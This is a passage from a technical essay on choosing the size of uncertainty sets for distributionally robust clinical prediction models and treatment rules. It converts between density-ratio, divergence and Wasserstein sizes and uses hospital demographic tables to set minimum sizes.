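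Clinicians can discuss the size more easily when it is expressed as a shift in patient characteristics. For example, patients in training might have an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If only the average age changed, c = 20 would cover a hospital where it was 84. If the averages of ten features shifted by the same number of standard deviations, each could shift by only 0.77, and the average age could reach 67.

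The hospital in the illustration has means of 1.47 and 1.96, a distance of 2.45, which puts it almost exactly on the edge of the set, so c = 20 was about the smallest constant that would include it. To cover this one hospital, where the same bell-shaped mix had moved, the set also had to include every hospital that treats only a single 1-in-400 group. A robust rule has to do tolerably well at all of them, which helps to explain why the rule lost 37% of the attainable value in the training population. Mo and colleagues recommend their method when the two populations are relatively close.

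The zero in the table is correct. When a bell curve moves, the density ratio grows without limit in the tail, so no minimum share, however small, covers even a slight change in the mean. In practice this matters little. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation and α is 20%, only about 1 patient in 670 at the new hospital is of a kind that has become more than five times as common. The hospital is outside the set even though nearly all its patients are within the cap. An auditor who finds a breach of the cap should therefore check how many patients it involves.

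A value of c that performs well doesn't show how far two populations differ. Mo and colleagues also applied their method to an HIV drug trial, training on 651 patients, including 108 women, and testing only on women. A clinic that treats only women has a density ratio of 651/108, or about 6, for women, so the uncertainty set includes such a clinic once c reaches 2.46. The rules that did best for women came from c = 16.2, which is large enough to include groups as rare as 1 in 262. Each test set contained only 22 women, and the estimated treatment effects behind the rules may have been unreliable, so the result doesn't show that the female patients were such an extreme population.

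### Converting one size into another

An auditor comparing two methods needs all the set sizes on one scale. Recent treatment rules still use the same few sets, and Mandal analyses three of them together: the minimum share, the chi-square divergence and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The example is again the hospital with 60% older patients.

| How the size is stated | Value at which the set just reaches the hospital | Subpopulations that this value always admits |
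|---|---|---|
| Minimum share α | 0.33 | 33% of training patients or more |
| Robustness constant c, with k = 2 | 1.41 | 50% or more |
| Chi-square divergence | 1 | 50% or more |
| KL divergence | 0.38 | 68% or more |

All four values describe the same hospital, but the sets differ in which other populations they contain. If w is at most 1/α, then E_P[w²] is also at most 1/α, so the set with minimum share α always fits inside the set with c = 1/√α and k = 2, but the larger set also contains populations that the smaller one excludes. With α = 1/3, a kind of patient who makes up 1% of the training population can make up at most 3% of the target population in the minimum-share set. The same kind of patient can make up as much as 15% in the smallest chi-square set that contains the minimum-share set, because the chi-square set limits only the average of w², so w can be very large for a rare kind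 of patient.

That extra room can be useful when nobody is sure of α. Duchi and colleagues ran a simulation in which they trained models to withstand subpopulations of 15% or more and then tested them on the worst 5%. Of the three methods they compared, only the one built on an L^k-type limit still gave reasonable models. However, the set it uses is harder to explain.

Formulas for converting sizes can also make an uncertainty set more cautious than anyone intended. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) aims to protect users of online services without knowing which groups they belong to. It converts a minimum group share α into a chi-square radius of (1/α − 1)². A radius of 1/α − 1 is enough to include the group, and it is smaller for any minority group. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, a radius of 4 is enough,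 but the formula gives 16, which includes every group down to 5.9%. For a 5% group, 19 is enough, but the formula gives 361, which includes groups as small as about 1 in 362 people.

Papers also define the chi-square divergence differently. Mo and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of it, while Hashimoto and colleagues do not. A radius of 4 covers subpopulations down to 20% without the factor and down to 11% with it. Anyone who reports a radius should therefore give the formula next to it, because the same radius can define different sets.

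A chi-square radius that looks negligible may still matter. In an example from *Welfare at Risk* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, the weights of different groups changed by a chi-square divergence of 0.080. The calculation that ignored this change gave a value of −0.091, while the true value in the target population was −0.206, and no amount of training data closed the gap. In the age example, a divergence of 0.080, calculated without the factor of ½, corresponds to a rise in the share of older patients from 20% to 31%. On the same scale, c = 20 corresponds to 399. *Welfare at Risk* recommends a radius about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin for sampling error. This is sensible, but the developer still has to supply the expected shift.

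### A radius stated as a difference in treatment effects

Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, object that sizes based on density ratios are hard to interpret. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much one would have to alter the patients in one population to turn it into the other. Each patient has features X, an outcome Y₀ without treatment and an outcome Y₁ with it. Altering a patient costs

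$$|y_0-\tilde y_0|+|y_1-\tilde y_1|+\|x-\tilde x\|$$

where the tildes mark the new values. The distance between two populations is the average cost per patient of the cheapest way to turn one into the other. The set contains every population within a distance ε of the study population.

The largest possible difference in the average treatment effect between the study and any population in the set is exactly ε. The average effect cannot change by more than the average change in Y₁ plus the average change in Y₀, and both count toward the total change that ε limits. The difference can reach ε, because raising everyone's treated outcome by ε uses all of that total and raises the average effect by ε. If outcomes have a lowest and a highest possible value, the size of the effect cannot exceed the gap between them, whatever ε is. If a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg on average in a trial,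 ε = 3 implies that the average reduction at the new hospital will be between 5 and 11 mmHg.

A cardiologist can dispute the claim that the average effect at the new hospital is within 3 mmHg of the trial's, but accepting it does not establish that the hospital is in the set. Every population in the set meets this condition, but so do many outside it. For example, if everyone at the new hospital is ten years older and the drug works exactly as it did in the trial, the distance between the two populations is at least 10 when age is measured in years. It can be as little as 1 when age is measured in decades, so choosing the units is part of choosing the size.

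Adjaho and Christensen point out that the average untreated outcome can't differ by more than ε either, so a hospital's records from before the treatment arrived can help set the radius. If average blood pressure without the drug is 6 mmHg higher at the hospital than in the trial, ε must be at least 6. Even if the averages match, a small ε may not be enough, because the features or the effect of the drug may still differ.

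ε also does not limit how much worse a treatment rule can perform. If the features cannot change, the worst-case average outcome falls by exactly ε for every rule, unless it first reaches a lower limit on outcomes, so the best rule for the study population is still a best rule in the worst case, whatever the radius. If the features can change too, the fall can be several times ε. Adjaho and Christensen show this with an experiment that offered business training to 1,096 of 2,009 small firms in Kenya. Training raised profits by about 157 shillings on average, and the best simple rule gave it to firms whose earlier profits were between 40 and 3,034 shillings. A radius of 25 keeps the average effect between 132 and 182 shillings, but the worst-case average profit under the rule was more than 100 shillings lower than in the experiment. Small changes in earlier profits can move firms across a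 cutoff, so that firms that would gain a lot miss the training and firms that would lose from it receive it.

These figures also depend on an assumption about how each firm's profits with training relate to its profits without it, because nobody can observe both for the same firm. Under the assumption most favourable to the rule, it still beat training nobody up to a radius of about 70 shillings, but under the least favourable one it did so only up to 3 shillings. The same problem arises with patients, because each receives only one of the treatments. A clinician may therefore understand ε easily and still not know how well the treatment rule would perform for future patients.

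### Worst cases chosen by features or by outcomes

The figure of 0.18 for model A at α = 0.5 is for a worst half chosen by age alone. A joint set can also choose patients by their outcomes. If the losses are error rates, its worst half contains all the misclassified patients, so the error rate there is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. At α = 0.14 the rate reaches 1, whereas it never exceeds 0.30 when patients are chosen by age alone.

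If two older patients have identical records and each has a 30% chance of a wrong prediction, the prediction may turn out wrong for only one of them. An outcome-level set includes a hospital that admits only patients whose predictions turn out wrong, but no real hospital can select patients this way unless something unrecorded distinguishes them. Duchi and colleagues therefore average the loss over all patients with the same features before looking for the worst subpopulation. This averages out chance errors, but the average loss stays high for any kind of patient for whom the model predicts poorly.

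In a simulated dataset, 15% of patients have outcomes that follow one straight line exactly, while the other 85% follow a different line with a lot of random noise. Ordinary training fits the majority and has a high loss for the minority. The feature-level worst case picks the minority. The outcome-level worst case tends to pick noisy patients from the majority, because they have the largest individual errors, so it overestimates the loss and largely overlooks the minority.

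When models are compared by error rate, the outcome-level version has a more basic fault, because the set size stops affecting which model is chosen. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this worst case ranks models exactly as their average error does, as long as the worst case is below 1. For a minimum share α, the worst case is the average error divided by α. The three models from the earlier comparison have average errors of 14%, 16.8% and 19%. With α = 1/3, their outcome-level worst cases are 42%, 50.4% and 57%, so A comes first. Their feature-level worst cases are 22%, 18.4% and 19%, which puts B first. A developer who uses the outcome-level set may believe that a small α gives protection, but end up with the model that ordinary training would have chosen.

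Averaging by features is difficult because each patient has only one outcome, so nobody observes the expected loss for patients with that exact record. Li and colleagues estimate it with a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the features. If the second model is too crude, it predicts 0.14 for everyone, and the worst half looks like the average. If it memorises the outcomes, it reproduces the outcome-level figure of 0.28. The right answer is 0.18. To guard against memorising, Li and colleagues fit the second model on one part of the data and find the worst subpopulation in another, then correct for the remaining error. An auditor given a worst-case figure should ask to see the second model, since it can change the result as much as α does.

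### What no size can include

Reweighting cannot add a kind of patient that the training data lack. Shrinking α towards zero or raising c without limit therefore only brings in more extreme mixtures of the kinds already there. The HIV trial enrolled people with CD4 counts, a measure of immune function, between 200 and 500. A clinic whose patients have counts of 150 is outside the set at c = 20 and would still be outside it at c = 2,000. Mo and colleagues cite a study of American women with HIV which found that the entry criteria of many trials run by the same research group would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the women.

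This assumption can hold formally and still fail in practice. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, a group that makes up 1 in 400 has two or three members. The uncertainty set includes a hospital where every patient belongs to that group, but the estimate of the model's performance there is based on only those two or three people.

A Wasserstein set can include kinds of patient that the study never enrolled, which Adjaho and Christensen count as one of its advantages. But the developer has to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. That assumption can fail, because CD4 counts of 190 and 200 are very close whether or not the drug works equally well at both.

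Enlarging the set doesn't relax whatever it holds fixed. For model A, a set that varies only the age mix has a worst-case loss of 0.30 at every α of 20% or less. If the model's loss for older patients at the new hospital is 0.40, no value of α will reveal it. Adjaho and Christensen similarly criticize the method of Mo and colleagues for assuming that patients with the same features benefit equally in both places, which they call "arguably very restrictive." Whether a hospital's demographics can reveal such differences is a separate question.

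A large c may still help a little by accident. In another simulation, Mo and colleagues gave the population two hidden subgroups that responded differently to treatment. One subgroup made up 75% of the training population but 10% of the target population, which breaks the assumption that treatment effects stay the same. The ordinary rule achieved 69% of the value of the best linear rule, and a robust rule whose uncertainty set was sized using 50 randomised patients from the target population achieved 76%. Most of the loss remained, even though the constant could be as large as 10, which for k = 2 admits any recorded group of at least 1 in 100 patients.

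## Turning a hospital's demographic statistics into a minimum size

A hospital that cannot share patient records can often share counts of its patients by age band or racial group. These counts set a lower limit on how far the hospital's patients differ from the training population, so they can show that some set sizes are too small.

The developer must first sort both populations into the same groups, which can be harder than the arithmetic. The documentation for the *patient* table in eICU, a public database of US intensive care records, describes a single ethnicity field whose options include Asian, Caucasian, African American and Hispanic. UT Southwestern's *Demographics* page lists race in one field and Hispanic ethnicity in another. A White Hispanic patient could count as Hispanic in eICU and as White in a UT Southwestern race table. A hospital with two fields can cross-tabulate them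 to imitate the single list. If it can supply only separate race and ethnicity tables, the safest comparison is Hispanic patients against everyone else.

Let p_g be the share of group g in the training population and q_g its share at the target hospital. The developer divides q_g by p_g for every group. The set can include the hospital only if

$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{\max_g\,(q_g/p_g)}\qquad\text{and, for } k=2,\qquad c\ge\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{q_g^2}{p_g}}$$

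Both limits follow from the definitions of α and c, because the sum under the root is the average of the squared ratios over the training population. A smaller α or a larger c means a larger set, so both formulas give a minimum size. For the hospital with 60% older patients, they again give α = 1/3 and c = 1.41.

### Two intensive care hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied whether adding records from other hospitals improves intensive care models for particular racial groups. They count stays by race at each of the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays, so one patient can appear more than once. Two of these, hospitals 199 and 243, differ a great deal.

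| Group | Stays at 199 | Stays at 243 | Ratio, training on 199 | Ratio, training on 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3 (0.12%) | 24 (0.85%) | 7.19 | 0.14 |
| Black | 42 (1.66%) | 873 (31.06%) | 18.69 | 0.05 |
| Other | 48 (1.90%) | 83 (2.95%) | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| White | 2,434 (96.32%) | 1,831 (65.14%) | 0.68 | 1.48 |

The shares leave out two stays at 199 and one at 243 that belong to none of the four groups. A developer who trains on 199 and wants the set to include 243 needs an α of at most 0.053 or a c of at least about 2.52. Black patients contribute 5.80 of the 6.35 under the root. A developer who trains on 243 and deploys at 199 needs only an α of at most 0.68 or a c of at least about 1.20.

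The requirement differs so much between the two directions because hospital 199 has very few Black patients. A group drawn from its records to match the race mix of 243 can include at most 42 stays by Black patients. These must make up 31% of the group, so the group can contain only about 135 stays, or 5.3% of the 2,527 available. In the other direction, a group drawn from 243's records to match 199 can include all 1,831 stays by White patients and about 70 others, for a total of about 1,900, or 68% of the records. The ratio in this direction is limited because White patients already account for 65.1% of stays at 243, so even a hospital with only White patients would have a largest ratio of 1/0.651, or 1.54, relative to 243.

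These sizes measure how much two populations differ, but a model may still perform equally well in both. Tan and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the change in a racial group's share of the training data and the change in the model's accuracy for that group.

### Why demographics give a floor and never a ceiling

A demographic table merges patients who differ in many other ways, and merging can only lower the two measures. A merged group's ratio is an average of the original ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For the sum under the root, suppose that a table merges groups a and b. Putting the terms over a common denominator gives

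$$\frac{q_a^2}{p_a}+\frac{q_b^2}{p_b}-\frac{(q_a+q_b)^2}{p_a+p_b}=\frac{(q_a p_b-q_b p_a)^2}{p_a p_b\,(p_a+p_b)}\;\ge\;0$$

Merging two groups therefore lowers the sum, unless they have the same ratio, in which case the sum doesn't change. If the eICU table had only two groups, White patients and everyone else, the largest ratio for a developer training on 199 would fall from 18.7 to 9.5, and the required c would fall from 2.52 to 1.93.

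Repeatedly merging full patient descriptions into broader categories can produce any demographic table, so the values computed from the table cannot exceed the true ones. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that both measures belong to a family of distances called Rényi divergences. The divergence of order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-square divergence, which here equals the logarithm of the sum under the root. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) notes that dividing a population into a finite number of categories cannot increase these divergences. *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016) gives the result for any mapping from detailed descriptions to coarser ones, for every order from 1 upwards.

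No similar upper limit exists for the true values, so although a demographic table can show that a set is too small, no table can show that it is large enough. For example, the hospital with the dialysis unit had the same age mix as the training data, so its age table would allow an α of 1, but its share of patients with kidney failure was ten times as high, which requires an α of 0.1 or less.

The minimum size also depends on which patient features the set covers. The proof assumes that a patient's features determine the patient's group. If the set covers only age and blood results, a difference in racial mix doesn't establish a minimum size, because the two hospitals could still have the same distribution of ages and blood results. To use racial statistics, the developer has to include race among the features that define the set, though the model itself need not use it.

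### More detail, fewer patients in each cell

Adding a variable to the table can raise the minimum size. Suppose people aged 75 or over account for a third of Black patients' stays at hospital 199 and half at hospital 243. The ratio for older Black patients is then 1.5 times 18.7, or 28. The largest permissible α falls from 0.053 to 0.036, and the required c rises from 2.52 to 2.66, even if the age mix in the other racial groups is the same at both hospitals.

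Diagnoses and clinical practices can matter much more than demographics. Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose sepsis models came from hospital A, describe a hospital B in the same network with a similar patient population. The age distributions were nearly alike, and women made up 42% of patients at A and 39% at B. The largest ratio for sex is 61/58, for men, so α can be as high as 0.95. Sepsis was slightly more common at B (2.8% of encounters against 2.1%), which lowers the limit to 0.75. But clinicians at A ordered a lactate test, a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis, for 11% of patients, and those at B for 23%. If the features include test orders, α can be at most 11/23, or 0.48, which a developer could not have learned from the age and sex tables alone.

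The proof holds for true shares, but a developer can only estimate them, and finer tables also make the estimates less precise because their cells are smaller. A 95% interval for the ratio of 18.7 runs from about 14 to 25, mostly because hospital 199 has only 42 stays by Black patients. This interval treats stays as independent, so the true uncertainty is wider because some patients have repeated stays. The ends of the interval correspond to limits on α of 0.073 and 0.039. An auditor who wants to reject a set as too small should use 0.073, since sampling error could explain a smaller discrepancy. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of including the hospital should use 0.039.

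The count of Asian patients at hospital 199 is only three, which makes it almost useless for this purpose because the interval for their ratio runs from about 2 to 24. If the count had been zero, the ratio would have been infinite and no α or c would have been enough, even though the hospital may well admit an Asian patient next month.

With many cells, chance alone can produce a large ratio. Suppose two hospitals have identical patient populations and 2,500 records each, and a developer divides the patients into 100 equally common kinds, with about 25 records of each kind per hospital. The largest of the 100 ratios would typically be about 2, which seems to require an α of 0.5 when the correct value is 1. The estimate of c would be only about 1.04, because it is an average over the cells rather than the most extreme value. Merging small cells reduces the error from chance and, by the argument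 above, cannot make a valid floor invalid.

### A prediction checked at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues used the difference in test ordering to choose a set size, then compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy observed at hospital B. They used the set described earlier, in which only test ordering may change. For each share of hospital A's patients, they recorded the percentage of the worst subpopulation of that size who had the test. This percentage reached B's 23% when the share was 0.39.

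The share of 0.39 is smaller than the 0.48 that comes from dividing 11% by 23%. A subpopulation with a share of 0.48 can have an ordering rate of 23% only if it includes every tested patient. The worst subpopulation leaves some of them out, because the search selects for high losses and the model presumably does worse on some kinds of patient when the test is missing. It therefore has to be smaller before 23% of its members have had the test. So 0.48 is the minimum size for including a hospital with B's ordering rate, while 0.39 is a size at which the worst case has that rate.

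If B differed from A only in its ordering habits, and stayed within the limit set by a share of 0.39, the model's accuracy at B should be no lower than the predicted worst case. The observed accuracy was lower than at A and roughly equal to that worst case, well within its 95% interval. This is encouraging because the uncertainty set's size came from a single statistic that a hospital laboratory could supply without sharing patient records.

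This evidence comes from only one pair of hospitals in one network. The set held the rate of sepsis fixed, but the rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at B, which may account for some of the fall in accuracy. We shouldn't expect such close agreement in general, since conditions at a real hospital may be milder than the worst case.

### Keeping only the populations that match

A set large enough to include hospital 243 also includes many populations very different from 243's. With α = 0.053, it contains a hospital whose patients all resemble the sickest 5.3% of stays at hospital 199, whatever their race. The developer already knows the racial mix at 243 and has no reason to guard against a different one, so it is better to use the table to keep only the populations with that mix.

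*Confidence Interval Construction for Causally Generalized Estimates With Target Sample Summary Information* gives a general way to write such statistics when no individual records are available from the target population. Each statistic is the average of some function h_j of a patient's features. If the function is 1 for patients over 75 and 0 for everyone else, its average is the share of patients over 75. If it is age itself, the average is the mean age, and adding the average of age squared fixes the variance as well. Combined with a minimum share, the set becomes

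$$\mathcal{U}=\left\{Q:\; w\le \frac{1}{\alpha}\;\text{ and }\;\mathbb{E}_Q[h_j(X)]=\bar h_j\;\text{ for every } j\right\}$$

where h̄_j is the value that the hospital reports.

Suppose that half of the older patients in the running example are frail. Model A's loss is 0.40 for frail older patients, 0.20 for other older patients and 0.10 for younger ones, so its average for older patients is still 0.30. Older patients make up 20% of the training population, and the hospital reports that they make up 60% of its patients.

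| Populations allowed | Frail older | Other older | Younger | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with α = 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 60% older, with no limit on the density ratio | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.28 |
| 60% older and α = 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.26 |
| 60% older, half of them frail | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.22 |

Knowing the age mix lowers the worst case from 0.30 to 0.26. The remaining gap between 0.26 and 0.22 depends on how common frailty is among older patients at the new hospital, which the age table does not show. The developer still has to choose α for the features that the statistics leave out.

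The floor is also the smallest size at which these two requirements can both be met. If α is above 1/3, no population can have 60% older patients and stay within the limit on the density ratio, so the set is empty. When the hospital supplies several tables, such as one for age and one for race, the best floor is the smallest size at which some reweighting of the training patients matches all of them.

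If the variables are independent in the training population, the chi-square divergences for the separate tables add up to a lower bound on the overall divergence, and this sets a minimum for c. The race table for hospitals 199 and 243 gives a divergence of 5.35. If older patients also made up 20% of stays at 199 and 60% at 243, the age table would add 1, raising the required c from 2.52 to √7.35, or about 2.71.

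### Means and variances on their own

Statistics like these can also define a set without any limit on the density ratio. *Robustifying Trial-Derived Treatment Rules to a Target Population* (Zhao, 2017) does this for linear treatment rules. The method estimates which of two treatments suits each trial participant better and groups the participants by that treatment. For each group it calculates the means and covariances of the features, weighted by how much the choice of treatment matters if the aim is a high average outcome. The set allows the target population's means to differ from these by up to ν and its covariances by up to ρ. The rule maximises the smaller of the benefits it can guarantee to the two groups, so it can be chosen without knowing how common each group is at the new hospital.

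A hospital's published averages cannot be used directly in these conditions, because they describe all patients together, while the method needs separate averages for the patients who would do better on each treatment. Zhao treats ν and ρ as known in the theory and suggests trying several combinations in practice, so choosing the set's size still means choosing these two numbers. Only ρ appears in the final formula for the rule's coefficients, so agreeing on ν, which limits how far the average patient may differ, would not change them.

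Zhao applied the method to data from 751 patients in a prostate cancer trial. The robust rules had estimated values of 754 to 765 days, compared with 711 and 749 for two ordinary methods. But the standard errors were about 70 days, and the test patients came from the same trial, so the comparison provides little evidence about a different population.

Mo and colleagues object that a set defined only by such moment conditions can be very large. The inequality behind Zhao's method shows how large. Suppose the average patient in one group lies d standard deviations on the correct side of the line that separates the two treatments. If only the mean and covariance are fixed, the rule is guaranteed to give the better treatment to only a fraction d²/(1 + d²) of the group. For d = 2 this is 80%, whereas if the features were normally distributed it would be about 98%. The figure falls to 80% only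 if a fifth of the patients lie right at the line and all the others lie at a single distance from it. The rule has to guard against this population even though no clinic has one like it. A limit on the density ratio excludes it when the training patients are spread out, because a few kinds of patient would have to be enormously more common than in training.

### Combining means with histograms

In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) build a separate uncertainty set for each source of information and guard only against populations that belong to all of them. They mention a small community hospital that supplements its few records with data from a large academic centre. However, their experiment with summary statistics uses credit records to predict whether a client will default.

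In that experiment, the developer never sees the records. One uncertainty set contains every population whose means, variances and covariances for numerical features, such as age and credit limit, are close to noisy published values. The other contains every population close to a noisy histogram of categorical features, such as education and repayment status. Şen and colleagues trained a neural network on each set alone and on their intersection, then compared each version's loss on new clients with the loss of a benchmark model that had access to the records.

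When the statistics came from 6,000 records, the loss was 32% above the benchmark with the moments alone, 35% with the histogram alone and 18% with both. With 18,000 records, these figures fell to 24%, 8% and 6%. More data helped little with the moments alone because they don't restrict the categorical features, including repayment history, which carries most of the predictive information. The worst-case distribution can therefore change those features freely. This supports the objection by Mo and colleagues, at least for moments that leave out important features.

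Developers should be careful in applying these results to hospitals. Both statistics described the population that supplied the test clients, apart from sampling error, and Şen and colleagues calculated the size of each set from the known amount of noise. A similar calculation can set the tolerance around a hospital's age table, which also describes the target population directly, but no such calculation exists for the distance between the hospital and the training population. Finding the exact worst case in an intersection can also be computationally infeasible, so Şen and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, which makes the result somewhat more conservative.

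A table also gives no information about features it omits. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, propose analyses for cases where a trial recorded a characteristic that changes a treatment's effect, but the target population's data lack it. These analyses show how the estimated effect depends on what one assumes about the missing characteristic.

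### Which patients the statistics should describe

The shares q_g should describe the patients who will receive the model's predictions or the rule's recommendations. *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals* similarly takes people eligible for the trial as the target population for treatment effects. Census figures for a hospital's catchment area describe residents, most of whom are not in hospital. Because older people are admitted more often, training patients would differ from residents even at the hospital that supplied the training data.

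Figures for all admissions can mislead in the same way. Tan and colleagues also give race counts by type of admission for MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. A developer might train a model on the emergency admissions and want to use it for the urgent ones, which the database treats as a separate category. The group "Other" makes up 13.7% of emergency admissions and 42.6% of urgent ones. The ratio is 3.1, so α can be at most 0.32. If the developer used the shares for all three types of admission combined, the largest ratio would be 1.06 and an α of 0.94 would seem small enough. Urgent admissions are only 3% of the total, so they hardly affect the combined figures.

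The size of the "Other" group may partly reflect how staff fill in forms. In eICU, "Other/Unknown" is a single option, and the table by Tan and colleagues has no column for Hispanic or Native American patients, so "Other" presumably includes them as well. This group makes up 1.8% of recorded stays at hospital 264 and 20% at hospital 167, a ratio of 11.4, while the share of Black patients is about 7% at both. Going by these counts, a developer who trains on 264 needs an α of at most 0.088 to include 167. The difference may come from a large Hispanic population near 167 or from staff there often leaving a patient's race as unknown, and only someone who knows how the hospital collects the data can tell which.

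A hospital may also have records that list no race. At hospital 264, 88 of the 3,745 stays belong to none of the four groups, more than the number in either the Asian or the "Other" group. If a developer trains on 264 and leaves these stays out, the largest ratio at hospital 243 is 4.3, for Black patients, and α can be at most 0.23. If all 88 patients were Black, the ratio would be 3.3 and the limit on α would be 0.30. To get a floor that holds whatever race the missing patients are, the developer should count all of the training hospital's missing patients as members of the group when calculating p_g, and none of the target hospital's when calculating q_g.

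A hospital's patients change as neighbourhoods age and nearby hospitals open or close, so the year of collection matters. The eICU database covers patients discharged in 2014 and 2015, according to PhysioNet, which distributes it. The shares for hospitals 199 and 243 therefore illustrate the calculation but would be a poor basis for choosing a set size today. A developer should ask for data from the most recent full year and several earlier ones, and repeat the calculation for each. If the largest permissible α has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20 over five years, a model that will stay in use for another five years may need a larger set than one based on the latest year alone.

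## Whether demographics reveal changes in care and outcomes

Two hospitals with identical demographic tables can still treat, test and code their patients differently. One may start antibiotics for suspected sepsis an hour sooner than the other, or record as sepsis what the other records as pneumonia. The floor calculated from their age and race tables would be α = 1, meaning no shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes such conditional shifts to different standards of care and to unrecorded prognostic factors, such as genetic changes in tumours, that are more common at some centres than others. A demographic table lists none of these, but it could still be informative about them if hospitals whose patients differ a lot in age also tend to differ a lot in unrecorded ways.

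### Treating the differences as random

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, propose a model in which this is true. In it, the gap between two populations results from many small errors in data collection, such as batch effects and convenience sampling. They don't believe these errors are "adversarial in nature", so they treat them as random instead of planning for the worst case.

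Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe a simple version. Divide all possible patients into many small cells, each defined by features and outcome together, and each equally common at the target hospital. Then give every cell a random weight, and let the training population contain the cells in proportion to their weights. Because the cells include outcomes, the weights change both the patient mix and how patients with given features fare. Let f be any quantity that one can calculate from a patient's record, such as age, and let σ_f² be its variance among the target hospital's patients. The average of f over n training patients, written f̄, then has the variance

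$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\delta^2\cdot\frac{\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

The variance on the left covers both the random weights and the sampling of patients. If δ = 1, the two populations are the same and only sampling error remains. A larger δ means a stronger shift. The same δ applies to every f, so it inflates the uncertainty about average age and average mortality by the same factor. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that, under some regularity conditions, any random shift with no preferred direction has this property.

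A hospital's published averages are then enough to estimate δ. If the hospital reports averages μ₁ to μ_K for K features, and the training data have averages X̄_k and standard deviations s_k, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n\,(\bar X_k-\mu_k)^2}{s_k^2}$$

Suppose 1,000 training patients have an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new hospital reports only that its patients' average age is 61. Then δ̂² = 1,000 × 1²/10² = 10, so every standard error should be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as usual. If 10% of the training patients died, the usual 95% interval for mortality is 10% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. For the new hospital, it widens to plus or minus 5.9 points.

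One average is far from enough to estimate δ², however. Under the model, each feature's contribution varies so much by chance that a value of 10 is compatible with any δ² from 2 to 1,000, the largest value the model allows here. With ten unrelated features whose contributions average 10, the range narrows to 4.9–31. Most demographic tables have only a few variables, some of them related to each other.

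The estimate can also help set the size of an uncertainty set. Sampling accounts for 1 of the 10, and dividing the remaining 9 by n gives a shift variance of 0.009. Every average then differs between the two populations by about 0.095 of its standard deviation (√0.009). A chi-square set of radius ρ in which both features and outcomes may change allows the average loss to rise by up to √ρ standard deviations. Covering 1.96 times the typical difference requires a ρ of about 0.035, which corresponds to c = 1.02.

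This set is tiny and probably doesn't include the target hospital. In the version of the shift model in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026), the shift variance is the variance of the cell weights divided by the number of cells. The chi-square divergence between the populations is therefore about 0.009 times the number of cells, or 9 for 1,000 cells. The small set is enough for a clinical model fixed in advance because random changes in thousands of cells mostly cancel out in the model's average loss. They may not cancel if the changes at the new hospital tend to fall on patients the model serves badly.

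### Evidence from repeated psychology experiments

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for this pattern in 680 studies at 65 sites. The data came from two projects, Pipeline and ManyLabs1, in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. Jin and Rothenhäusler report that 25 laboratories in Pipeline tested 10 hypotheses on 29 populations.

The comparison depends on measuring both kinds of shift in standard deviations. Let m(x) be the expected outcome in the training population for someone with features x. For an average outcome Y, standardised measures of covariate shift and conditional shift take the form

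$$t_X=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[m(X)]}{\operatorname{sd}_P(m(X))}\qquad\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[Y-m(X)]}{\operatorname{sd}_P(Y-m(X))}$$

Under the random-perturbation model, the shift in the part of the outcome that the features explain and the shift in the part they leave unexplained have the same typical size once each is divided by its standard deviation. Without that division, they can look unrelated. If the features explain 10% of the variation in outcomes, the unexplained part has three times the standard deviation of the explained part, so the same standardised shift moves the average outcome three times as far. Adjusting for the features would then remove only a small part of the difference between sites, even though the shift in those features correctly indicates how large the rest is likely to be.

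*Beyond Reweighting* reports that the conditional shift was far from negligible, but that its standardised size was often no larger than that of the covariate shift. This pattern is useful for building intervals that are right most of the time. It is less useful for choosing an uncertainty set, which is meant to cover the sites where the conditional shift is larger.

Using the regularity improves intervals. Jin and Rothenhäusler note that in that evaluation, intervals that allowed only for covariate shift contained the target site's result much less often than they should. In their own analysis of Pipeline, they used each site in turn to predict the results at every other site. Two standard methods that adjust for covariate shift had large errors, and their 95% intervals had low coverage. A method that estimates the strength of the random shift and widens its intervals accordingly had reliable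 coverage. For one hypothesis, it also reduced the typical error by up to 40%.

They repeated the test on 13 panels of participants that another team had deliberately chosen to differ. The new methods' intervals met or exceeded the intended coverage in every panel. Of the two standard methods, one often fell short and the other came close.

These conditions favour the model. The Pipeline laboratories all used the same experimental materials, and the project's leader invited them because the original findings were expected to hold there, so any remaining differences were likely to be small and accidental. Even the deliberately varied panels ran the same experiment with different participants. Hospitals do not follow a common protocol and are not chosen for their similarity.

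### The nearest thing to a clinical replication

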